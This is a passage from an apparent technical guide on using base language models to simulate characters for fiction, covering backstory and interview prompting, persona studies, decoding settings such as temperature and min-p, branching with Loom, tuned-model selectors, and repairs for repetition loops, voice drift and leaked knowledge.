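To get richer stories, they replaced the single question with a series of open interview questions from an oral history project. A base model answered each one with all its earlier answers in the context. The transcripts averaged 2,500 tokens, and some reached 5,000, about ten times the length of a typical Anthology story.

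In long transcripts, the base models had more chances to make mistakes. A narrator raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state, or an answer might end with a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. A tuned model therefore checked every answer and rejected any with factual contradictions, computer code, swapped speakers or similar faults. It didn't rewrite answers or judge the opinions in them. The base model then generated a new answer to replace each rejected one. This process produced about 40,000 backstories.

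The tests came from three studies of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. In one, people rated both parties on qualities such as morality and intelligence, and a party's own members rated it about 1.6 points differently from its opponents. Mistral Small, a base model, produced a gap of about 0.1 when prompted with demographic questions and answers, 1.0 with Anthology stories and slightly more with the interviews, so most of the increase on this measure came from adding a life story, and little came from making it longer. The interviews helped Llama 3.1 70B more, raising the gap for Democrats from 0.38 to 0.76.

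Kang and colleagues report improvements of up to 87% in Wasserstein distance. The advantage over Anthology is usually much smaller, and Anthology did better in some cases, such as Republican answers from Qwen2.5 72B in the party ratings.

They also gave GPT-4o the backstories along with expert-style notes on each person. The average gap between the parties in its answers was close to the gap in people's answers, but its answers varied only about half as much as people's did. In a novel, this would make the opinions of characters in the same party too similar.

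The same paper varied the stories one feature at a time, using Mistral Small and the study in which partisans guess how the other side rates them. The match improved with more stories and with longer ones, as the average length rose from 598 to 2,107 words. Filtering out inconsistent answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. For someone writing a single character, removing contradictions is therefore at least as worthwhile as adding more backstory.

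*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) extended the method from opinions to actions, using games in which players share money or trust someone else with it. Simulated partisans favoured their own side, as people had in experiments spanning more than a decade. In the September 2026 paper, Kang and colleagues argue that asking a simulated person what they just did is more reliable than asking what they will do, because people often fail to carry out the intentions they write about. To find out whether a character would open a letter addressed to her husband, a writer can move the story to the next morning and have her tell a friend what she did with it.

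### Anamnesis, a ready-made library

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh et al., July 2026) puts both methods behind a web interface. The platform stores 35,000 backstories with probabilities for each narrator's demographics. A user can request women aged 18 to 24, for example, and the program ranks the stories by how likely their narrators are to fit. If the library lacks a category, such as marital status, the program can run a new question on each story. Users can also run the same survey with only a short demographic description to see what the backstories contribute.

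Yu and colleagues repeated the three Pew tests with Llama 3.1 8B. The distances were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, which are 23% to 37% lower than the better baseline's. This is a larger improvement than in the original experiment, which used a much larger model.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a tuned model, choose between captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. With backstories, the majority choice matched the human winner in 59.2% of 49 contests, compared with 51.0% for short demographic prompts, a difference of only four contests. The average share of votes for the winning caption, which is firmer evidence, rose from 52.0% to 59.8%.

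### Binding with the person's own words

Backstories take up a lot of the context window, and some people have left letters or interviews but no life story. The September 2026 paper argues that short samples of someone's dialogue can also get a base model to write as that person. Demographics can be collected afterward by asking the model about the speaker it is already writing.

The evidence is the Berkeley comparison described earlier, in which every conversation included at least one earlier turn from the person whose part the model had to continue. But Kang and colleagues compared types of model on the same conversations. They didn't remove the person's earlier turns or replace them with a backstory, so the results don't show how much those turns helped keep the model to that particular person.

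The layout of the samples may matter too. *Meet Your Favorite Character* (2022) describes experiments in which a base model with 3.8 billion parameters was given only a few lines from each fictional character. One prompt gave just the character's name and show, and another listed the lines as quotations. The proposed method presented each line as a reply in an invented conversation. For example, "I don't hold with umbrellas" reveals little about the speaker in a list, but as a reply to a stranger offering to share one in a downpour, it shows how the speaker treats kindness. The conversation format also means the document already shows the character answering when spoken to.

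With a large collection of lines, a program can choose the ones most relevant to the current scene. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small tuned model that works this way, drawing on about 80,000 dialogues from more than a thousand characters. This should also work with a base model, as long as it doesn't just copy the selected lines into the continuation.

Speech samples work best when the prompt also includes some facts about the speaker. *PersonaArena* (2026) cites earlier interview-style tests with fictional characters, in which imitating a character's language was not enough to reproduce their psychology. A model can copy a miser's way of speaking and still have him lend money to a neighbour.

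### Characters the model already knows

For a famous character, a name can replace pages of backstory. As the *Sandman Slim* monologue showed, a base model can simulate a novel's characters without being able to recite the book. This works only if the training data contains the fiction. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), a survey of role-playing models, recommends including a substantial number of novels in pretraining, based on its authors' own experience of training models.

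Experiments that change only the names show how much a model may rely on them. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) replaced the characters' names in 508 questions about scenes of mock politeness but kept the dialogue, plot and relationships the same. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points in four of the five models. The models had to follow instructions and answer in a fixed format, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a base model.

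A famous name can also bring in several versions of the character. Sherlock Holmes appears in Conan Doyle's stories, but also in reviews, films, parodies and a lot of fan fiction. The model may mix these versions over a long scene or settle on the wrong one. If Holmes says "Elementary, my dear Watson", the model is probably drawing on an adaptation, because the phrase isn't in Doyle's stories. A prompt with a magazine heading from the 1890s and a paragraph in Watson's voice makes Doyle's version more likely.

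Before building a long prompt, a writer can check which facts about a character the model already produces by starting an encyclopedia entry on the character and generating ten continuations. The prompt can safely leave out correct facts that recur, but it needs to include facts that change from run to run.

Most measurements of how faithfully models play famous characters come from tuned models. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), for example, scored characters' knowledge, style and consistency over long dialogues, using seven tuned models and no base models. Its results may not carry over to a base model continuing a script.

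### Establishing an invented character

An invented character has no stored knowledge to draw on, so the document has to supply it. A scene does this better than a description because it shows how traits work together. Suppose a landlady is mean with money and also lonely:

> "You've had your half hour, Mr Lowe." Ada Crimmond took the key out of the gas meter and put it in her apron. "If you're cold you can come down and sit with me. I've got mine lit anyway."

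If the prompt only listed "mean" and "lonely", the model might write a miser who complains about having no visitors. In the scene, Ada gets company through her meanness. Her lines also show how she speaks and give her a habit that later scenes can use.

After one scene, Ada could still be several different women. She might be joking, or she might have designs on Mr Lowe. A second piece of evidence from elsewhere in the document, such as a letter from a former lodger about the Christmas dinner she charged for, rules out more of these possibilities than another speech about the meter would.

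A writer with no character in mind can let the base model invent one by adapting the interview method:

1. Write an interviewer's introduction and an open question about the person's life.
2. Generate 20 answers, discard any with contradictions or stray web text, and keep the most interesting.
3. Ask the next question with the chosen answer still in the document, and repeat.
4. After five or six answers, begin the story beneath the transcript.

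The character's name needs some care, because a familiar one could bring in details from a book the model has memorized. A landlady named Mrs Hudson, for example, could lead the model to add a detective like Sherlock Holmes. *Speak, Memory* (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 fill in missing names in passages of fiction. When their answers were wrong, the names were more likely to come from books they had memorized than from books they hadn't. Using a larger model won't necessarily produce a subtler character. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in stories written by smaller and larger models and found almost the same range of types, though the smaller models' characters were somewhat more stylized.

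### Keeping several characters distinct

All the characters in a scene share one implied author. As the scene gets longer, the model has more evidence of that author's style, and the characters' voices can drift towards it. Each character therefore needs lines near the start that are distinct enough for a reader to tell who is speaking without the names. For example, Ada might give orders and never ask questions, while Mr Lowe apologizes before he says anything. Different aims help as much as different vocabulary, because two people who want different things rarely respond to a remark in the same way.

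*DialogueScript* (2022) compared two ways of generating a three-person scene. One used a separate model for each character, each trained further on positive, neutral or negative dialogue from film and television scripts. The other used plain GPT-2, a base model, to write all the characters' lines after a prompt that gave a one-sentence setting and a greeting from each character.

A prompt writer can get some of the benefit of a separate model for each character without any training. Before each line, a program gives the base model a document with only the next speaker's backstory and speech samples, followed by the scene so far. This keeps one character's backstory from influencing another's voice, and keeps each character's secrets out of the others' prompts. But it requires a new prompt for every change of speaker, and the shared scene can still make the voices more alike.

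A writer with access to the model's probabilities can check the result by swapping the speaker labels. If Ada's line is almost as probable after "Mr Lowe:" as after "Ada:", the prompt has not made the two characters distinct.

### Matching a population is not matching a person

The Pew results compare groups of answers, and a simulation can match a group's answers without matching those of its individual members. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question. A simulation that also produces 60 yeses but assigns them at random has a Wasserstein distance of zero, yet it agrees with the individual people only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Moon and colleagues' consistency measure is more demanding, since it checks whether the same opinions go together, but it doesn't test whether the simulation matches individuals either.

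In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two groups of Americans would be more likely to choose a given answer. The models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the human respondents were split into two halves, the halves agreed 95% of the time. The base models on their own scored 54% to 70%, so choosing a base model did not fix the low accuracy.

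Persona effects also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers estimated how strongly each attribute affected a model's answers under some prompts, then used those estimates to predict its answers under a reworded one. In all six models, new estimates from the reworded prompt gave better predictions than the old ones. Predictions often suffered less when only the examples changed. A writer who changes a prompt's framing may therefore need to check again that a cautious character still seems cautious. These experiments used short trait statements, fixed profiles and forced choices in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't directly test a long life story in a larger model.

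Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, studied which facts about people are worth including in a profile. They scored players on features of their past behaviour in economic games, then simulated different players under new rules. The best single-feature profiles predicted the results better than no profile or a general-purpose persona, and profiles with every feature gave no clear further benefit. Features from one kind of game often helped little in another, and sometimes made predictions worse than no profile. The study measured populations and did not test whether a simulated player behaved like the same individual in a new game.

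This seems to conflict with the finding that longer interviews help, but the two studies added different kinds of material. A longer, coherent life story may help the model infer who is speaking, while more scores on a form may only add noise. Either way, a detail is worth including if it bears on what the character is about to do. Demographic details barely improved predictions of individual responses in Binz and colleagues' psychology experiments, perhaps because they had little bearing on those responses.

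The objection matters less for Ada Crimmond, because she has no real counterpart for the model to misrepresent. She needs to be believable and consistent with her earlier scenes. For a real person, matching the survey answers of people of the same age and politics is very weak evidence that the model has captured that person. A better test is to hold back some of the person's real answers, then compare the probability the model gives them after that person's backstory with the probability it gives them after the backstories of several similar people. If the person's own backstory doesn't make the answers more probable, the model has probably captured only the type of person.

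## Sampling, branching and selecting continuations

A prompt that gets the model to simulate Ada Crimmond consistently can still lead to thousands of different scenes. The final scene depends on the decoding method, which is the program's rule for choosing each token, and on whoever selects among the results.

### Decoding settings on one example

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists next-token probabilities for a fantasy scene that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". The columns for temperatures 1 and 3 below come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from them.

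| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 3 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3% | 97% | 11.9% | 81.7% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| lasted | 9.5% | 1.8% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| between | 6.2% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 0 |
| left | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| would | 3.2% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seemed | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 2.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
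| all others | 5.8% | under 0.1% | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Here it would always write "was", and every run from the same prompt would produce the same story.

Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. For a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

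Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and "was" is about seven times as likely as "lasted". At 0.5 it is 55 times as likely, and at 3 only twice. The bottom row shows the danger of high temperatures. Thousands of tokens that together had 5.8% of the probability at temperature 1 have nearly two thirds of it at 3, and most of them make no sense after "ensued".

The last three columns show the probabilities at temperature 1 after each method removes the improbable tokens and rescales the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p. Here the running totals are 70.3%, 79.8%, 86.0% and 90.5%, so four tokens stay. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Here the fraction is a tenth, and a tenth of 70.3% is about 7%, so only "was" and "lasted" stay.

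Some programs apply the temperature before the top-p cutoff, and others apply it after. If top-p comes first, only four tokens remain, and temperature 3 then gives "was" 42% and each of the others 17% to 22%. If the temperature comes first, top-p keeps 90% of the probability in the flattened distribution, including a great many tokens that made no sense. Settings copied from one program can therefore produce very different prose in another.

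### What the settings do to a story

The mixture formula describes sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff, where a base model's output follows the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures make the most likely choice at every token even more likely, so the text moves towards stock phrases and the most typical speaker.

Drawing from the full distribution can also cause problems, because some of the improbable tokens it picks are mistakes. If one token in a hundred is such a mistake, a 300-token passage has only a 5% chance of containing none, and the model continues the text as if each mistake belonged there. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives the example of a Victorian story in which a character takes out a mobile phone. GPT-3's continuation would often explain the phone by turning the story into a dream or a simulation.

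Readers also dislike stories sampled with too little randomness. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. At temperature 1, top-p 0.9 scored 7.67 for quality and 7.04 for diversity. Top-p 0.1, which is greedy whenever the top token has a probability of 10% or more, scored 5.96 and 2.40. Each setting had only one set of stories, but such a wide gap in diversity is unlikely to be due to chance. Greedy decoding also makes endless loops more likely, as *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found with very long documents.

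Raising the temperature without cutting off unlikely tokens quickly ruins a story. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), stories sampled without a cutoff at temperature 1.5 won 0% of their comparisons with stories sampled using min-p. Text can degrade even with a cutoff. In *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025), high temperatures lowered the MAUVE score of Llama 3.1 8B with top-p from 29.08 to 1.48 on a 100-point scale.

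Changing the temperature also did not meaningfully reduce the similarity of tuned models' plots in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), which compared human and model stories written for the same 44 Reddit prompts. A program took one story as a reference and judged which of two others had the more similar plot. When the reference was by one of the larger models, the program in most cases chose a second story by the same model 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was human, it chose a second human story only 30.8% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether base models' plots are as similar, because Thennal D K and Hatzel dropped their base model after it failed to write coherent stories or keep to the word limit.

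### The dispute over min-p

The case for min-p is that a story needs a loose cutoff in some places and a strict one in others. Nguyen and colleagues note that a writer wants many options when naming a new character and very few when the name comes up again. They compare a battle scene with a sentence about rainbows in which the next word is almost certainly "light". At temperature 3, top-p gives "light" a probability of 38%, while min-p gives it 81%. In their creative writing test, GPT-4 Turbo chose min-p at temperature 1.5 over ordinary sampling at temperature 1 in 56.5% of comparisons.

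Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the readers' ratings and found that the original analysis had omitted a third of them, the scores for sampling with temperature alone. They ran 12 comparisons between min-p and the other methods. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with readers, in which, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p did better only at settings that produced worse stories than other settings could. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, in both base and tuned versions, on school mathematics. The sampling methods did about equally well once the settings of each had been tuned to the same extent.

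Later results fit the critics' reading. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding*, top-k beat min-p in 54% of story comparisons and top-p beat it in 51%. The min-p stories also shared more wording with one another than those from any other method. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) supports the narrower claim that min-p protects against high temperatures. On general requests, the win rates of top-k and top-p fell to single digits or nearly zero as the temperature rose from 1 to 3, while min-p still won about half its comparisons. However, *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that min-p text also becomes less coherent as the temperature rises.

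No cutoff can do everything Nguyen and colleagues want it to do. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) note that a spread-out distribution can mean either that many continuations are good or that the model is uncertain which one is right. For example, the probabilities look the same when a landlady in a story could say anything and when the model is uncertain of her lodger's name.

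Temperature 1 with a mild cutoff, such as top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.05, is a sensible starting point for generating fiction with a base model. Adjusting these settings further will probably improve a story less than writing a better prompt or generating a few more continuations to choose from.

### Branching with Loom

A text can continue in many ways from any point, so the texts a model could write form a tree. Most programs don't show this tree. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* notes that a player can erase an output and try again but sees only the current branch. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes language models as "multiverse generators" and reports on an early GPT-3 interface that lets writers see the branches as they work. Janus, who compiled "Prophecies", built a tool of this kind called Loom.

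The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* lets users generate and browse branching continuations inside a note-taking program. When the user presses Ctrl+Space, the plugin requests several continuations of the text before the cursor and adds each one to the tree as a child node. A sidebar shows the tree and the settings, and another pane shows the full text of the current node and its siblings.

The prompt for the weighbridge story, for example, ended with the clerk going out in the wet to look in the cab. The four continuations here are invented.

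| Continuation | What it would do to the story | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| there was Len, sat up straight in his funeral suit. | Shows the ghost the editor said nobody sees | Reject |
| the seat was still pushed back for a taller man. | Suggests Len without showing him | Extend |
| the lad asked what I was after, and I said a spanner. | Gives the clerk a secret and the lad a voice | Keep for later |
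| I felt a chill run down my spine. | Could belong to any ghost story | Reject |

The user selects the second node and generates again from its end. If the next batch is poor, the problem may be in earlier text. For example, the mention of the taller man may have led every branch to describe the lad's legs. The user can then return to the earlier node and extend the continuation with the spanner instead, without losing the first attempt. The user can also edit the text, since the model will continue an altered sentence as readily as one it generated.

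The user also decides how long each continuation should be. Generating twenty tokens at a time gives the user close control over the plot, but twenty tokens are too few to show whether a voice will last. Several hundred are enough, but they take longer to read, and rejecting a long continuation often means losing good sentences along with the bad. Long continuations are most useful at the start of a project, when the user is still testing the prompt, while short ones work better at a turning point in the story.

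### How many continuations to read

An early GPT-3 tester estimated in 2020 that one in five GPT-3 completions was good, compared with one in 50 to 100 for the largest version of GPT-2 after further training on poetry. The smallest version of GPT-2 took a few hundred attempts to produce a good completion, while GPT-3 sometimes needed only three, without any such training.

If one continuation in five is acceptable, a batch of eight has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of containing at least one acceptable continuation. If only one in 50 is acceptable, the chance falls to about 15%. The calculation assumes that continuations fail independently, which isn't true when a bad prompt causes the failures. For example, if an editor's note in the prompt makes every narrator pompous, eight more continuations will have the same flaw.

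Branching helps most with long texts. Suppose a story needs ten acceptable passages and each sampled passage has a one in five chance of being acceptable. A single run succeeds about once in ten million tries. A user who reads eight continuations at each step gets through all ten steps 16% of the time, and one who generates another batch whenever a batch fails will nearly always finish.

### Letting a tuned model choose

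Reading eight continuations at every step is slow for a person, so a tuned model can do it instead. In what Kang and colleagues call the tandem method, a base model proposes several candidates and a tuned model picks one. The tuned model has to return the candidate word for word, so it can't rewrite the line in an assistant's voice.

Kang and colleagues built two versions. In one, the selector first plans what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates against the plan. In the other, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes them all.

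The main test used the base version of Mistral Small 24B to propose continuations and the tuned Qwen3 14B to select among them. On the MultiWOZ conversations, the pair ordered requests, answers and thanks more like people did than any single model. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the pair scored 0.280 for sequences of three turns, compared with 0.330 for the Mistral base model alone and 0.389 for the tuned Qwen3 alone. For single turns, the pair's distance was 0.088, about half that of either model alone.

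Selection reduced variety somewhat. The first three numeric columns below show the number of distinct continuations out of eight, as measured by the Vendi score, and the last two show MAUVE scores.

| Conversations | Mistral base | Tandem | Mistral tuned | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| WildChat | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
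| LMSYS-Chat | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DialOp | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The proposer and selector together lost between 10% and 22% of the base model's diversity, so Kang and colleagues are generous in describing the two as close. On WildChat, the pair was less varied than the tuned Mistral. It was still far more varied than the selector writing alone, which produced only 3.3 distinct comments on Reddit. The large gain in MAUVE on MultiWOZ depended on the proposer. With the Qwen3 base model as proposer, the score fell to 0.40, well below the 0.71 that this base model reached without a selector.

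A selector's bias could do more harm in fiction than in these conversations, none of which is fictional. Ada Crimmond's best line may be her meanest, and a tuned model that favors agreeable characters will tend to reject it. The model may also reject a pointless remark that makes a scene sound like real talk. Kang and colleagues identify a related problem with judges who score one reply at a time. If the judge always rewards the most human-sounding reply, giving that same reply every time scores best, although real people vary.

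The second version of the tandem method limits the selector's influence. Taking the first candidate that passes is the same as sampling from the base model and discarding failures, so the selector's preferences among acceptable lines have no effect. The criteria should cover only definite faults, such as a contradiction, the wrong speaker or stray web text, because asking whether a line is well written would reintroduce those preferences.

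### The selector's share of the text

The person who selects continuations is partly the author of the text, and information theory limits how much they can add. Picking one of eight continuations contributes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Twenty such choices contribute up to 60 bits, enough to single out one path among about a billion billion. The actual contribution is usually smaller. For example, a reader who rejects four of the eight as nonsense and picks at random from the rest contributes one bit.

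The selector's 60 bits are a small part of the information in the wording. The Mistral base model has a perplexity of 17.2 on its own Reddit comments, or about four bits per token. At that rate, twenty continuations of 40 tokens contain over 3,000 bits. But the selector can use all 60 bits to control one thing, such as whether the narrator starts to suspect that she is fictional.

If the narrator is suspicious in 5% of continuations, a batch of eight will include a suspicious narrator about a third of the time, and twenty batches almost certainly will. A user who finds that continuation interesting will extend it, and the model will then write more suspicion because the document now contains it. The finished story proves that the model can produce a suspicious narrator, but it is very poor evidence that the model tends to produce one.

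*Janus' GPT Wrangling* quotes a Harry Potter story in which the characters discuss magical books whose contents seem to be aware of themselves, but calls the example a "rigged demo". Janus had spent a long time choosing among branches and then picked a favourite result, and the article quoted the best parts of it. Each of these selections made the model look more self-aware.

Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing their samples at random. For the perplexity comparison, Kang and colleagues scored one randomly chosen continuation from each context instead of the best of the eight. A writer has no reason to publish a random story, but can still say how the published one came about. An honest note gives the model, the full prompt and the settings, the number of options at each step, who chose and on what grounds, any edits, and how many complete attempts the writer threw away. For the weighbridge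 story, it might read:

> Trinity-Large-TrueBase continued the frame printed above at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. At each of 20 points I read eight continuations of about 40 tokens and kept the one I liked best, preferring any that hinted at Len without showing him. I went back four times and changed two words. This is the best of three finished stories. Five unselected continuations, drawn at random, follow it.

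The random continuations may be the most useful part of the note because they show how much of the story's quality came from the model and how much from the person choosing.

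## How simulations fail, and how to test and repair them

When most continuations in a batch share a fault, choosing among them won't help, and the writer has to look for the cause in the document or the settings. The table lists the common failures and what to try first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line repeats without end | Each repeat makes the next more probable, and the cutoff removes the alternatives | Delete all the repeats and loosen the cutoff | Strong, but mostly from tuned models |
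| The story becomes a review or a new story | The text looked finished, or its type was unclear | Leave something unfinished | Moderate, includes base models |
| Characters sound alike or swap lines | One implied author and unclear attribution | Go back to the first line that either could say | Weak, mostly users' reports |
| A character's nature or aim fades | Recent text outweighs the early description | Show the trait again just before it matters | Good for tuned models, thin for base models |
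| A character knows too much | The fact is in the document or the training data | Take it out of the document | Clear cases, but few with base models |
| A slip turns into a plot about dreams or simulations | Oddities in published stories are usually deliberate | Correct the slip before continuing | Users' reports, with a plausible mechanism |
| A very good character turns bad | Stories often set up virtue in order to betray it | Replace praise with ordinary conduct | Disputed |

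### Repetition loops

If Ada Crimmond says "I've got mine lit anyway" three times in a row, the model will very likely write it a fourth time, and each repeat raises the probability of the next. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when a loop like this can still end. Inside a loop, the text so far is known exactly, so the chance that the loop continues is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the sentence has ten tokens and each stays at 95%, plain sampling writes one more copy 60% of the time and ten more copies 0.6% of the time.

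Top-p 0.9 can prevent a model from escaping a repetition loop. When the next token in the loop has at least 90% of the probability, top-p discards every alternative, and the loop runs until the length limit. Min-p 0.05 has the same effect when no other token is at least a twentieth as likely as the top one. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before the top-p cutoff reduces the required probability from 90% to about 82%. Chen and Wang tested 11 tuned models on repeated sentences and phrases. With top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of these were still locked over the last ten repetitions, compared with none under plain sampling.

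The repair is to delete every copy after the first, since the copies make the next one probable, and then generate the next few dozen tokens at temperature 1 with no cutoff. If the loop comes back, the scene may have run out of material, and a new event, such as a knock at Ada's door, may help more than any sampling setting. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked base and tuned models for lists of 25 facts where far fewer existed. Weaker models repeated earlier items, while stronger ones made up new ones. Random sampling reduced repetition and increased invention, which suits a story better than a list of facts.

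Many programs also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared. It works poorly for dialogue, because speaker labels and line breaks have to recur. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) gives an example in which a high penalty changed the stock phrase "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

A more selective sampler, called DRY, penalizes a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found that DRY cut the share of tokens extending a repeated run of four or more from 12.4% to 6.5%. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, asterisk and quotation mark. Chen and Wang show that loops with only short stretches between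 these marks can therefore escape the penalty. In all 199 loops that survived DRY in their free-generation tests, the longest such stretch was seven tokens or fewer. Dialogue in which two characters keep answering "Yes" and "No" is this kind of loop, so writers still have to watch for it.

Researchers disagree about whether loops come mainly from repetition in the training data or from something in the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same data and found that one family got stuck on a single token while others did not. The test started from two random tokens with no prompt, so it is weak evidence about stories. Still, the result is a reason to try a different base model when one loops constantly.

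### A jump to another kind of document

Base models often keep writing after the text they were asked for is complete. Ivgi and colleagues call this a "topic change", in which the model finishes a list or biography and starts a new one. Similarly, if story 7 in a numbered collection ends with the weighbridge clerk closing her book and going home, the most likely next line is the heading of story 8. A program can stop generating at that heading. A writer who wants the story to continue can delete its last paragraph, so that the text breaks off with a lorry still on the weighbridge.

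A jump in the middle of a scene usually means that the text so far fits more than one type of document. An early GPT-3 tester found that prompts for literary parodies kept producing one-line reviews of famous novels, or fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Writing the first two or three sentences of the parody into the prompt fixed this. Base models also occasionally go off topic when the document type is clear, and the only remedy then is to generate again.

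### Voices that merge or swap

The evidence here is thin. *Impressions from base gpt 4*, one user's notes on OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 base model, is the closest source. The user reports that the model imitated their voice well at first, but began to sound like continental philosophy on some branches. It also drifted from their voice whenever they stopped choosing only continuations they might have said themselves. The user had no permission to publish the outputs, so nobody can check these observations. The makers of the long interview backstories also used a tuned model to filter out faults, including swapped speakers, which suggests that such swaps happen fairly often.

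Both faults tend to spread, because one line in the wrong voice becomes an example of how that character talks. The writer should go back to the first line that either character could have said, rather than the first one that sounds badly wrong. In prose, an action such as "Ada wiped the knife" before a remark can identify the speaker and give the model another cue about her character. In a script, the writer can check whether the repair worked by swapping the labels and comparing the probabilities, as described earlier.

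### Drift and forgotten goals

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single turn, and a high-school student who suddenly reasons like a postgraduate. They measured three kinds of inconsistency in long dialogues. The first measure compares each line with the original description. The second compares it with all the speaker's earlier lines, and the line fails if it contradicts any of them. The third uses the dialogue so far to answer questions about the character, then compares the answers with the description. This can detect that a socially anxious man has gradually come to like parties, even if none of his lines contradicts another.

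The models were all tuned, and they drifted even though the program restated their role at every step. Further training with these measures as the reward cut inconsistency by more than 55%. A writer using a base model usually won't want to train it, and faces a different problem. Tuned models tend to drift towards being cheerful and helpful, while base models are known to lose track of goals.

A goal, like the weighbridge clerk's bad hip, has to come up again shortly before it matters. If Ada wants Mr Lowe to stay until spring, she can keep moving a calendar to where he will see it. If she has already drifted from that goal, the writer has to delete the scenes that show it, because a new reminder would compete with several pages of evidence that she has stopped caring.

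### Knowledge the character should not have

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes early reveals in interactive versions of films. Indiana Jones complains about snakes before the scene that is meant to reveal his fear of them. In *Toy Story*, before any toy has met the newcomer, the narration gives away his name by stating that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear".

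A prompt with a line such as "Ada doesn't know about the letter" can lead the model to write Ada as if she does, because a secret that the narrator mentions in fiction usually comes out. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested scenes where the context included a fact and said that the character didn't know it. Small formatting changes determined whether the character spoke and acted without using the fact. One repair the paper tries, which builds on an older idea, is to rewrite the context from the character's point of view before the model answers. With a base model, the simplest version is to narrate from Ada's point of view and leave the letter out until she finds it.

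Facts in the model's weights are harder to remove. A schoolboy may explain compound interest too well, or a landlady in 1931 may be uneasy about 1939. A model trained only on older text would mostly avoid the second error. *CHARM* (2026) distinguishes failing to recognize what a character couldn't know from recognizing it and using the fact anyway. Kang and colleagues found that base models make many typical human mistakes, but less often than people do. They are exploring a version of the tandem method in which a tuned model estimates how likely someone with the character's background is to know a fact. If the estimate is 30%, the program would accept a knowledgeable answer 30% of the time and otherwise ask for another answer without that fact. They haven't reported results yet. For now, including a sample in which the schoolboy gets a sum wrong is probably the best way to make later errors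 likely.

### When an error becomes part of the story

The Victorian character's mobile phone, mentioned earlier, is the best-known example of a model making a slip and then generating an explanation for it. Once the phone appears in the text, the model has to predict how a document containing it would continue.

Authors and editors remove accidental phones from Victorian novels, so most of those in print are there on purpose. Suppose that before a phone appears, the probability is 99.5% that the story is an ordinary historical novel and 0.5% that it involves a dream, time travel or a simulated world. If a phone turns up in one ordinary novel in 100,000 and in one in ten of the others, its appearance multiplies the odds of the stranger kind of story by 10,000, from 1:199 to about 50:1. These figures are invented, but almost any plausible ones would also favor the stranger kind.

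Characters in such stories notice that something is wrong and ask whether they are dreaming. Some decide that their world is artificial and ask who or what is producing it. Metafiction and articles about language models both contain answers, so the characters may turn out to be generated by a machine that writes text. This happens to be true, but the model can write it without observing itself.

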